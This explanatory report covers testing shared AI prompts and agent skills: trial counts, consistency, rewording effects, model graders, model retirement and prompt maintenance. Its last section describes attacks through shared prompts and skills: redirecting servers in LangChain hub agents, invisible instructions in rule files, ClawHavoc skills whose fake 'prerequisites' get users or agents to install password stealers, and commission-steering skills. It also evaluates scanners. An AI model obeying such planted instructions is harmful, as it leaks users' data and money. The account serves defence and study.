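PromptBase's single test prompt shows that a template can match its examples once. A buyer also wants to know how often the template will work on their own material, and whether it works better than a request they could write themselves. Anyone with access to the model can test both with a small experiment, and a library can run the same experiment on a larger scale.

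### A test that a buyer can run

To test the prompt for summarising contracts, the tester first has to turn the seller's description into a claim that could be false. "Professional contract summaries" is too vague for any result to contradict. A better claim is that each summary correctly states the parties, how long the contract lasts, the payment terms and how each side can end it, and adds nothing that isn't in the contract.

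The tester then picks the contracts without relying on the seller's examples. The safest method is to number the contracts in a folder and let a random number generator choose ten, because people who choose by hand tend to skip awkward cases, such as a bad scan or a contract with three amendments. For an image template, such as the cutaway template, a library could test it on subjects drawn from a long list of common nouns, such as "submarine".

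The tester also has to set the pass rule before seeing the results. Here, a summary passes if all four items are right and nothing is invented. A tester who sets the rule afterwards may overlook a missing termination clause in a well-written summary. Writing down the correct answers for each contract in advance makes grading faster and fairer.

Next, the tester runs the prompt on each contract several times, in a new conversation each time, and does the same with a plain request such as "Summarise this contract, including the payment terms and how each side can end it." Both prompts need the same model and settings. Without this comparison, a good score may only show that the model is good at summarising contracts. If possible, a second person should shuffle the summaries so that the grader doesn't know which prompt produced which.

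Running two prompts three times each on ten contracts produces 60 summaries. Grading them at two minutes each takes two hours, which is too much work for someone who bought a $4.99 prompt to read one contract. The test makes more sense for a firm with hundreds of contracts, or for a library that can publish the result to all its users.

### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose the prompt succeeds on nine contracts chosen at random, with one run each. A prompt that fails on 28% of contracts would still pass nine in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.72 multiplied by itself nine times is 0.05. So at 95% confidence, nine successes in nine trials leave room for a failure rate of up to about 28%. With n trials and no failures, the limit is:

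1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random trials, all successful | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

This calculation applies only to inputs chosen at random, and a seller's nine example pictures are not a random sample. A seller who makes 30 attempts with a template that works half the time has a more than 99% chance of getting at least nine good pictures. A buyer therefore can't tell from nine good examples whether a template works half the time or almost always.

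Comparing two prompts takes more trials than most people expect. To tell an 80% success rate from a 90% one, a tester needs about 200 trials of each prompt. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the prompts are equally good. Telling 85% from 90% takes nearly 700 trials of each, while telling 50% from 90% takes only about 20.

Testing both prompts on the same inputs can reduce the number of inputs needed. If the better prompt succeeds on every input where the worse one does, fewer than 80 inputs can be enough to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one. If the two prompts' failures are unrelated, using the same inputs doesn't help, and the tester still needs about 200.

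A buyer with 20 contracts can thus tell whether a prompt is much better than a plain request, but not whether it is slightly better. A difference that small will rarely matter to someone who summarises a few contracts a month.

### Repeats, inputs and models

An overall success rate doesn't show whether a prompt always fails on some inputs or sometimes fails on all of them. Suppose the contract prompt is run ten times on each of ten contracts and passes 80 of the 100 runs. It might fail every time on two of the contracts, or twice on each of the ten.

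If the prompt fails every time on two contracts, running it again won't help, and the user has to learn which contracts to avoid. The 100 runs also provide little more information about new contracts than ten runs would have, because each contract always gives the same result. If the failures are spread evenly, the user can run the prompt three times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 90% of the time if the errors are independent.

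| Consistency across | Keep the same | Change | What a failure looks like | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Prompt, contract, model | Nothing; run it again | The notice period is 30 days in one summary and 60 in the next | Run it several times and compare |
| Inputs | Prompt, model | The contract | Leases come out well, but software licences lose their renewal terms | Limit the prompt to suitable contracts |
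| Models or versions | Prompt, contracts | The model | A new version ignores the requested layout | Retest, then revise or withdraw the prompt |

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 100 times with each of four prompts. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o got about 47% of the questions right in most attempts, but only about 36% in at least 90 attempts and 30% in all 100. The first figure might matter to someone who can check several answers against one another, but someone who will act on a single unchecked answer should care about the stricter ones.

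### Does special wording help?

The same experiment tested a popular kind of prompting advice by opening the request with either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". GPT-4o's success rates with the two openings differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over all 198 questions, the openings differed significantly in only one of six comparisons, by 6.6 points on GPT-4o mini.

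Someone who tries a more polite and a less polite wording on a single question could easily conclude that politeness matters a great deal, and someone else could conclude the reverse. Sellers who refine a prompt on one favourite example can make the same mistake.

An instruction about the format of the answer had a clearer effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's share fell by 12.1. The share that each model got right in most attempts hardly changed, so the instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without increasing their knowledge.

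Later reports from the same group, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested other common techniques. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, telling a model that it is a world-class expert, offering it a tip or threatening it did not reliably make its answers more accurate. Asking models that answer directly to think step by step improved their answers modestly on average but also made them more variable. Models already trained to reason before answering gained very little and took 20% to 80% longer.

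These findings are evidence against prompts that rely mainly on a role, such as "You are a leading contract lawyer". They are less relevant to prompts that supply real information. All of these tests used questions with known answers, and a role may still change the tone of an advertisement, which could be what the buyer wants. In PromptBase's icon template, by contrast, "clay" and "white background" specify the product.

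### How sensitive models are to rewording

If small changes in wording had large effects, a carefully tested prompt could be worth buying even if it looked ordinary, but a buyer who changed a sentence might lose the benefit.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight fairly small open models on reworded problems. Another model wrote about 20 new versions of each of 500 problems from each of three standard tests, and a second checked that the correct answers hadn't changed. On school mathematics, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, but it got every version right for only 38.2% of the problems and at least one version right for 99.2%.

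The low figure of 38% counts only questions the model answers correctly in every version, so the score for a typical rewording can be much higher. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 21 right only about 34% of the time. The high figure counts questions the model answers correctly in at least one version, so it can overstate performance, especially on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that guessed afresh on each of 20 versions would almost certainly be right at least once.

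Some of the changes were also more than cosmetic. In the example that Phi-4 failed, the new version split a problem about the thickness of four books into separate questions, and the model replied that it didn't have enough information. A person would probably have solved it, but might have hesitated.

Two studies with milder rewordings found much smaller effects. *KairosAgent* (2026) reworded the instructions that told a forecasting system when to use its tools, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.95 points in any of three subject areas. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested 262 reworded prompts on four models and found no statistically reliable change in whom or what the models chose to deal with first in a described situation.

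These results are compatible because a new wording may improve some answers and worsen others while barely changing the average, as "please" and "I order" did. A library that reports average scores can mostly ignore small differences in wording, but a business that runs one prompt on the same kind of document every day has more reason to test two or three versions.

Some features of a prompt's wording predict how well it works. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 9,000 variants of 100 prompts for sorting software requirements into two types, using five open models and 625 requirements. The variants changed only the definitions of the two types. Measurements such as word length, sentence length and the number of conjunctions accounted for about 40% of the variation in scores. Patterns that make text harder for people to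 read tended to go with worse results, while variety of vocabulary made no difference.

A library could use such measurements to decide which prompts to test first. The measurements can't replace testing, because they leave about 60% of the variation unexplained. The percentage also doesn't show whether the differences between prompts were large enough to matter.

### What ready-made skills add

Skills for agents contain more than a choice of words, and there is stronger evidence that they help. For *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 87 tasks in eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist between one and four hours. A program checks each result, so nobody has to judge the answers. The researchers ran every task three times with suitable skills and three times without, on 18 combinations of a model and the agent program that runs it.

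This is a large-scale version of the buyer's test, with the unaided model as the baseline instead of the plain request. The skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

The gain depended heavily on the subject. It was 28.8 points in natural science, where tasks often need a specialised procedure, but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, which models already know well. In one task that involved replaying a record of stored data, the success rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

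The longest skills, those with comprehensive documentation, raised success rates by only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for standard-length ones. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than tasks with one, two or three. These differences may partly reflect which tasks had long skills, but the results give sellers little reason to lengthen a skill to make it look more valuable.

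Success rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues examined these tasks and found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used, or sent the agent to software it couldn't fix when something went wrong. The largest decline was only 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so chance may account for some of the declines.

The organisers rejected proposed tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare skills, but it removes many of the cases in which a user would install a skill and gain nothing. Users should therefore expect a smaller gain than the benchmark's average.

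*SoK* (2026) describes an earlier edition of SkillsBench, which had 86 tasks and seven combinations of model and program. Skills raised the agents' success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. The gain was nearly the same in the later edition, even though its agents did better without skills. But the tasks had also changed, so this doesn't prove that skills have kept their value.

### When agents have to find the skill themselves

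The benchmark supplies suitable skills, whereas a registry user has to find them. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, reproduced that problem with 84 SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,198 real skills. They made the conditions harder in stages:

| What the agent had | Success rate with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an order to load them | 55.4% |
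| The right skills, to load if it chose | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole collection, including the right skills | 40.1% |
| A search of the collection without the right skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit had disappeared by the last search, and the agent used a skill in only 16% of those runs. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower in that condition than with no skills. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. But with 252 runs per condition, 2.0 points is only about five runs, so it is safer to conclude that the skills didn't help.

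Liu and colleagues also argue that the skills in SkillsBench fit its tasks too closely. One task is to find the days when rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. Its three skills explain how to download water levels, give the address of a file of flood thresholds, and include code for counting flood days. Li and colleagues say that skill authors worked independently of the benchmark, and that Li and colleagues rejected any skill containing a task's file names, values or answers. A skill can pass those checks and still match a task much better than anything a user is likely to find, so the gain of 16.6 points is best read as what well-matched skills can achieve.

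Adapting a skill to the task recovered some of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of agents that doesn't come with skills, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 57.7% of tasks unaided and on 65.5% when it could search for skills and rewrite them first. Borrowed skills may therefore be more useful when they are adapted to the task than when they are used unchanged.

### Using a model as the grader

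Grading thousands of outputs by hand is expensive, so testers often have another model do it. They give the model the original request, the output and a set of criteria, sometimes with a correct answer, and it returns a score or a verdict. To grade a contract summary, the model might get a list of the correct terms and the question, "Does the summary give the notice period as 60 days?"

Kahveci (2026) describes PEDAL, a prompt library for science teaching that permanently stores every version of a prompt. A model, rather than a person, scores the outputs on five criteria, including subject accuracy and usefulness to the teacher. The site marks the highest-scoring version as preferred and shows it to visitors first.

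Storing scores with each version is an improvement on a star rating. But users paste the grading prompt into a model of their choice, so two versions may have been graded by different models. And if five versions are equally good, one will still score highest by chance. PEDAL uses a statistical test to compare versions, which reduces that risk but can't correct consistent bias in the grader.

Models used as graders are sensitive to wording too. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of the instructions for each of several grading tasks. One version asked whether a reply was "understandable", and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". People who compared the versions considered them largely equivalent. Five models then graded the same material with each version.

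The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the verdicts match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. Models given identical instructions five times scored 0.89. Human graders who worked from the different versions of the instructions scored 0.80. When the models worked from the different versions, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the study's text, or 0.40 according to the average in its results table.

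The models did best at checking whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) and worst at judging the general quality of a conversation (0.26). Rewording the grading prompt sometimes reversed the ranking of the systems under test, so a seller could find a wording that put their own product first without obviously cheating.

Summaries may be particularly hard to grade. When Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with the newer GPT-5.1's, agreement was 0.82 on tasks with objective answers but 0.25 on summaries. That is a reason to ask separately about the notice period and the payment terms instead of asking for a mark out of ten.

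Choosing a different grader can also change the size of an effect, so scores from different graders shouldn't be ranked together. Thakur and colleagues used models to reword the problems, check the new versions and grade the answers. With their first choice of models, rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one on 45.9% of problems. With other choices, the figure was between 34.0% and 36.2%, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed.

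Prompt injections can also distort a grader's scores. Wharton Generative AI Labs reports that, in about 40,000 grading trials, injections had almost no effect on most of the leading models but raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average. A library that uses a small, old model as its grader to save money takes a larger risk of inflated scores.

Checking results with ordinary software, as in SkillsBench, avoids most of these problems. Where that isn't possible, a tester can combine verdicts from several wordings of the grading prompt. Subasic and colleagues found that this made the verdicts more stable, and they got 86% of the benefit of all five wordings at about twice the cost of one. A person should also grade a random sample of perhaps 30 outputs without seeing the model's verdicts. If the person and the model often disagree, the tester needs to fix the criteria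 before relying on the remaining scores.

### Why a prompt stops being useful

A prompt tested on one model reflects assumptions about that model. Some of its instructions describe the job, such as "give the notice period". Others make up for a weakness in the model, such as "think step by step" or "don't stop halfway through the list". When a new model no longer has the weakness, these other instructions are at best unnecessary, and they can do harm, as the heavy procedures in SkillsBench did when they replaced a better method.

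A new model may also respond differently to the same words. "Brief" might produce five sentences on one version and two on the next. Even a small change in layout can break software that reads the output.

The owner of a prompt may have little control over when the model changes. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with two versions of GPT-5 whose retirement it had already announced. Users of the first four had 15 days to test their prompts on other models.

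OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It had withdrawn the model once before, but brought it back after some paying customers asked for more time, particularly for creative work. They also said they preferred its warmer style. A prompt for writing dialogue may well have depended on that style, and a newer model can be a worse match for such a prompt even if it scores higher on every benchmark.

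According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, custom GPTs that used a retired model moved automatically to the closest version of GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April. Because the switch was automatic, builders did not have to repair broken GPTs, but a custom GPT's behaviour could change without its builder editing it.

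OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that workspaces can turn on selected older models for a limited period while they update their custom GPTs. Builders could also test changes in a preview and restore earlier versions of their instructions, but this doesn't bring back the old model, so it can't undo a problem that the new model caused.

The retired models stayed available through OpenAI's API, which developers use to connect their own software to its models. A developer could therefore keep using GPT-4o after 13 February, but someone who had bought a GPT-4o prompt to paste into ChatGPT could not. Buyers can't learn about this difference from a marketplace listing marked only "tested on GPT-4o".

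### What happens when prompts move between models

A good way to test whether a prompt carries over to a new model is to tune it on the old model, run it on the new one, and compare it there with both a plain request and a prompt tuned for the new model. Few studies have done this, but related experiments give a partial answer.

SkillsBench ran the same skills on successive versions of two models in the same agent program, OpenHands. The skills added 11.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.4 with Opus 4.8. They added 16.8 points with MiniMax M2.7 and 23.3 with its successor, M3. The skills remained useful on both new versions. Their benefit fell for Claude and rose for MiniMax, but neither change is clearly larger than chance would produce.

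Changing the agent program had as much effect as changing the model. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in Claude Code, Anthropic's own program, compared with 11.1 in OpenHands. A skill's test record therefore needs to list both the program and the model.

Evidence is mixed on whether rewording a prompt affects different models in the same way. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), changing the forms of words in summarising prompts improved the results of one model, Command R+, by 23.6%, but made those of two smaller models, LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 7B, about 16% worse. Thakur and colleagues found more agreement between models, since the rewordings that hurt one model's results most tended to hurt the others' most too. All of these models are older or fairly small, and the results may not carry over to current ones.

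Sellers can reasonably expect clear descriptions of a job to keep working after a change of model better than tricks of phrasing do. They still need to test each prompt on the new model, and to retest the plain request alongside it. Suppose that on the old model the contract prompt succeeded 85% of the time and the plain request 60%, and that on the new model the figures are 87% and 88%. The prompt no longer adds anything, but a seller who checked only its own score would see a rise and call the move a success.

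### What maintenance involves

Companies have to maintain their system prompts for years, and these prompts show what goes out of date. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies. Most were leaked or reconstructed, so they may be incomplete, but 31 came from Anthropic's dated release notes.

Those official prompts show most reliably how much editing takes place. Over 12 releases of Anthropic's Sonnet models, each release added or deleted an average of 1,319 words in the prompt, and for the Opus models the average was 1,424. Five recent official prompts averaged 3,080 words, so a typical release changed the equivalent of nearly half the text. The leaked versions of Claude's prompts appeared to change more than ten times as much, but Patsakis and colleagues attribute this to the unreliable record of leaks.

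Repeated editing can leave a prompt with conflicting instructions. The study found requests for both short and thorough answers in 286 of the 407 prompts, and instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them in 85. Many of these pairs may be harmless, because one instruction can apply to simple questions and the other to complicated ones. A search for key phrases can't distinguish harmless pairs from real conflicts, so a person has to read the flagged passages.

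Prompts also contain facts that can soon go out of date, such as web addresses, model names and dates. One 34,900-word prompt had 922 such references. Most were repeats, and the 753 mentions of models used only 15 different names, but any of those names could become wrong without anyone noticing. Shared skills have the same weakness. The flood skill in SkillsBench is useful because it gives the address of the thresholds file, and it will stop working if that address changes.

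Patsakis and colleagues recommend managing prompts like software, with numbered versions, automatic searches for stale references and contradictions, and regression tests, which rerun old cases to check that a change hasn't broken anything. They studied only the text of the prompts, so their results don't show how much these measures would improve a model's behaviour.

Of the four public registries that Cao and colleagues examined, only ClawHub provided version information, and most of its software skills had never changed after their first release. One skill had reached 72 versions, but some long version histories consisted of repeated releases with no real changes.

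### A routine for retesting

A seller or library can keep a prompt working with a short record and a set of saved tests. The record should give the model's exact name and version, the date, the settings, any agent program used, and the version of the prompt. "ChatGPT" isn't enough, because it names a product whose models change.

The saved tests are the inputs, the correct answers and the pass rule from the first experiment. Thirty contracts would be a reasonable set for a prompt that people rely on. The set should include cases that failed before, since those are most likely to fail again. A library should also keep some cases private, because sellers will adjust their prompts until they pass the published ones.

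The tester reruns the set when the model changes, someone edits the prompt, or the agent program gets a major update. Rerunning a small sample every few months is also worthwhile for hosted products, in case the supplier has changed something without clearly announcing it.

Because the inputs are the same each time, the tester can look at the cases whose result has changed. Suppose 27 of the 30 contracts passed on the old model and 24 pass on the new one, with four new failures and one new success. That could easily be chance, so it makes sense to rerun those five contracts several times. Six new failures and no new successes would be much stronger evidence of a real decline, since a split that lopsided would happen only about 3% of the time if new failures and new successes were equally likely.

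The tester should decide in advance what each outcome will mean for the listing:

| Result on the new model | What to do with the prompt |
|---|---|
| It passes and beats the plain request | Keep it and update the test record |
| It passes, but the plain request does as well | Mark it as unnecessary for this model |
| It fails, but users can still get the old model | Offer it for the old model only |
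| It fails, and users can't get the old model | Revise and retest it, or stop selling it |

A prompt can be withdrawn from sale without being deleted. Earlier buyers may still use it through an API that offers the old model, and they need the text and its test record to decide what to do next.

Large marketplaces couldn't do all of this for every listing. Retesting PromptBase's 310,000 prompts on 30 inputs each, with a plain request run on the same inputs for comparison, would take 18.6 million runs for each new model. At one cent per run, that would cost $186,000 before grading. A marketplace could start with the prompts that people are still buying and hide the others until their sellers submit a new test.

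## Checking shared prompts and agent skills for hidden instructions

A prompt can do its job well and still contain an instruction that works against the person who borrowed it. If someone pastes in a long prompt for summarising contracts without reading it, the model treats all of it as that person's request. It will probably follow even an instruction near the end to leave out any clause about automatic renewal.

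### Chat windows and agents

A hidden instruction can do less damage in a plain chat window, where the model can only write an answer. It can spoil a contract summary or add a malicious link to it, but it can't send the contract to a stranger. An agent with access to files could open other contracts in the same folder, find a saved password and send both over the internet.

*ASTELD*, a study of agent programs (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), describes three conditions that together make prompt injection especially dangerous: the model can reach private data, it reads text from outsiders, and it can communicate with outside services. A chat window without tools does not meet the third condition. An agent running a downloaded skill often meets all three, and the skill itself is text from an outsider. Many chat services can now search the web or connect to email, so users need to consider what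 the model can reach even when they are using an ordinary chat window.

Skills also have fewer built-in limits than the original ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them. Each plugin could carry out only the operations on its published list, and its code ran on its maker's server. A skill's author doesn't have to declare what the skill needs, and its scripts may run on the user's own computer. A skill typically keeps its permissions after the user approves it once. In December 2025, researchers showed that an approved skill could use those permissions to run ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment.

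### Hidden settings and invisible characters

Two cases from 2025 show that reading the visible text of a shared prompt isn't always enough.

The first, which Noma Security discovered and named AgentSmith, affected LangChain's prompt hub. The hub also held ready-made agents, and an agent's settings could include the address of the server that handled its requests. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could publish an agent that sent requests through the attacker's server. When a user clicked "Try It", everything they typed or uploaded passed through that server, possibly along with the key to their OpenAI account. A company that copied the agent into its own workspace would keep leaking data with no visible sign.

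Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024. LangChain fixed it on 6 November and added a warning for anyone who copies an agent with such a setting. The public learned of the flaw in June 2025. The published account describes how the attack would work and names no victims.

A related weakness was later found in the software that programmers use to load prompts from the hub. A security advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), warns that a public prompt can carry settings that redirect an application's requests to an attacker. It advises developers to treat prompts as "executable configuration" and review them like code. The software now refuses public prompts unless a programmer turns on an option whose name begins with "dangerously". Prompts from a company's own workspace still load without that option, so an attacker with a stolen staff password could plant a malicious prompt there.

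The second case involved rule files, which contain standing instructions for AI coding assistants and which programmers share much as other people share prompts. In March 2025, Pillar Security showed that an attacker could hide instructions in such a file using characters that don't appear on screen, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Code via AI Code Editors* (2025). In its demonstration, a file that seemed to contain good practice for web pages made the assistant add a potentially malicious script to a page.

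The attack worked on both GitHub Copilot and Cursor. According to MSSP Alert's *Novel Attack Technique Weaponizes AI Code Editors*, their makers replied that users are responsible for reviewing the code the assistants write. This review happens after the assistant has followed the hidden instruction, though the advice is reasonable for a programmer who checks every line.

Visible wording can deceive people as well: Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that reviewers passed most prompts that subtly favoured one skill.

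### How the ClawHavoc campaign worked

The largest documented attack on a prompt-sharing site in early 2026 used instructions that anyone could read. It took place on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw became very popular at the end of January 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish a skill on ClawHub.

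*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. The security company Koi (2026) exposed and named the campaign on 1 February. Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov had audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent and confirmed each finding.

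Of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, 335 used nearly identical tactics. They promised things OpenClaw's users were likely to want. Koi lists 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools and 28 automatic updaters. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's own software, to catch people who mistyped it.

The instructions looked professional and often ran to 500 or more lines. Antiy suspects the attackers wrote them with AI. Under a heading such as "Prerequisites", the attackers claimed that the skill needed a helper program, often called openclaw-agent. They told Windows users to download a password-protected archive and run the program inside it. The instructions included the password, so the protection blocked only automatic scanners. They told Mac users to paste a command from a web page into Terminal, the program for typed commands. The command then downloaded the malware.

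Either the user or an agent with permission to run commands could carry out these steps, and the agent may treat a prerequisite as an ordinary part of the task. One such skill's own file contained no virus, so VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, described the skill's workflow as the malware.

On Macs, the helper was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents and the keys programmers use to log in to servers. It also looks for more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows program recorded what people typed.

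The remaining six skills in Koi's audit worked differently:

- Two were prediction-market tools with a hidden line among hundreds of lines of apparently normal code. Using the search function gave the attacker control of the computer.
- Three told cryptocurrency traders to install a fake login tool.
- One posed as a weather assistant and sent the attacker OpenClaw's settings file, which held the keys to the user's paid AI services.

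Neither Koi nor Antiy reports how many people lost data or money. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. The number of victims could be much lower, because a download did no harm unless someone, or their agent, also installed the helper, and some downloads may have come from researchers.

### Reconciling the counts

Three totals for ClawHub are in circulation, and they measure different things.

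| Count | Date in 2026 | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 341 of 2,857 (12%) | 1 February | Malicious skills in Koi's audit of everything then on ClawHub |
| 1,184 | 5 February | Malicious packages that had ever appeared on ClawHub, including removed ones, according to Antiy |
| 824 of more than 10,700 (under 8%) | 16 February | Koi's updated total after it continued scanning |

Li, Shu and colleagues present 1,184 as the total that investigators reached as their work widened, but that count is Antiy's, and it came 11 days before Koi's smaller count of 824. Antiy searched ClawHub's history, so its count could include packages that the site had already deleted. It may also include several versions of the same skill. Koi doesn't say whether its count includes removed skills or how many of the 824 belonged to ClawHavoc.

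Antiy's figure can't be turned into a percentage either, because the 3,498 skills on ClawHub when Antiy published were those left after a large clean-up. Koi's percentage fell because the registry grew nearly fourfold in about two weeks. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled over the same period, so the fall doesn't mean that the attacks had stopped.

Higher percentages in other reports often include careless skills as well as malicious ones. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security weakness. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that 283 of 3,984 skills on ClawHub, about 7%, exposed passwords or similar secrets. The security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads in what was apparently the same set of skills. Careless skills can also do harm, but their authors can fix them, so they don't have to be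 removed as malicious ones do.

### ClawHub's first response

ClawHub's operators removed most of the malicious skills by hand in the first days of February. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, also added a button for reporting skills. Each signed-in user could have up to 20 reports open, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill reported by three different users. This rule works quickly, but someone with three accounts could use it to hide a rival's skill.

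Later that month, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal. When someone publishes a skill, VirusTotal compares it with known files, and a Google model analyzes what its instructions and scripts do. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is "benign", adds a warning if it is "suspicious" and blocks downloads if it is "malicious". It also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that these scans would miss some threats, especially harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

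Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills still available to download. One account published two of them on 17 May, and both used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill contained a file so large that scanners probably skipped it.

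The other two used no malware. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers but instructed the agent to always use links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched its list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change the recommendations after people had installed the skill. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to promote a new token, which the publisher could buy first at the lowest price. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

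### How well scanners work

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of skill scanners. It includes 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. In 607 of these (86.3%), attackers hid the harm behind a false prerequisite. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 skills, so the collection mostly shows the habits of a few attackers. Only 12 skills were designed to change the agent's goals, identity or rules.

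A scanner that recognised only false prerequisites would do well on such a collection, so Guo and colleagues created 3,214 more malicious skills covering a much wider range of attacks. A model wrote each attack into a harmless skill, and a real agent ran the result in an isolated test environment. The researchers kept the skill only if the attack worked. Another 27 examples from the scanners' own test files brought the total to 3,944 malicious skills. For comparison, the researchers added 4,000 presumably harmless skills from among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

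Snyk's scanner raised 1,212 alarms, of which 1,130 were right, so its precision (the share of alarms that are right) was 93.2%. It missed 2,814 of the 3,944 malicious skills, so its recall (the share of malicious skills caught) was only 28.7%, and a clean result was little evidence that a skill was safe.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall, all 3,944 malicious skills | Recall, the 703 real ones | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
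|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full version | 80.5% | 98.4% | At least 92% | 937 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 71.4% | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 84.6% | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk | 93.2% | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 99.5% | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

The first three scanners use language models to read the skill. They catch more but also flag many harmless skills that install software or ask for a password for good reasons. Snyk's scanner relies on fixed rules, and VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware, so both raise fewer false alarms but miss more.

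VirusTotal's recall was 88% on the real skills but 22% on the whole set. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware, which were by far the most common kind, but only three of the 33 that mainly stole passwords or keys. The 88% figure is a fair guide to how it would handle another ClawHavoc, and the 22% figure to how it would handle attackers who change their methods. Its four false alarms probably understate how often it would wrongly flag harmless skills, because the ones in the test had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

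Guo and colleagues name Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal as the leaders on the real skills. But their breakdown by attack type implies that Sentry's scanner caught at least 648 of the 703 skills (92%), which would put it ahead of second-place VirusTotal. They also write in their summary that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection, but Sentry's caught 97.6% of those attacks.

The other scanners had more trouble with prompt injection. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. For instructions that made the agent give biased or false answers, it caught 35.8% and Cisco's scanner caught 32.1%. Such instructions are hard for a scanner to detect because almost every skill tells the agent how to answer. They are also the main risk for someone who pastes a borrowed prompt into a chat window.

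### The cost of false alarms

Half of the skills in the test were malicious, a much larger share than on ClawHub even during ClawHavoc. Precision falls when malicious skills are rarer. If a registry receives 10,000 new skills and 100 are malicious, a scanner with Snyk's error rates would catch about 29 of them and raise about 203 false alarms. About 12.5% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 93.2% in the test.

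At the error rates of Sentry's scanner, the same registry would catch 98 of the 100 harmful skills but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones. Checking every flagged skill, at five minutes each, would take about 200 hours. That may be worthwhile for a large company, but it is a lot to ask of volunteers.

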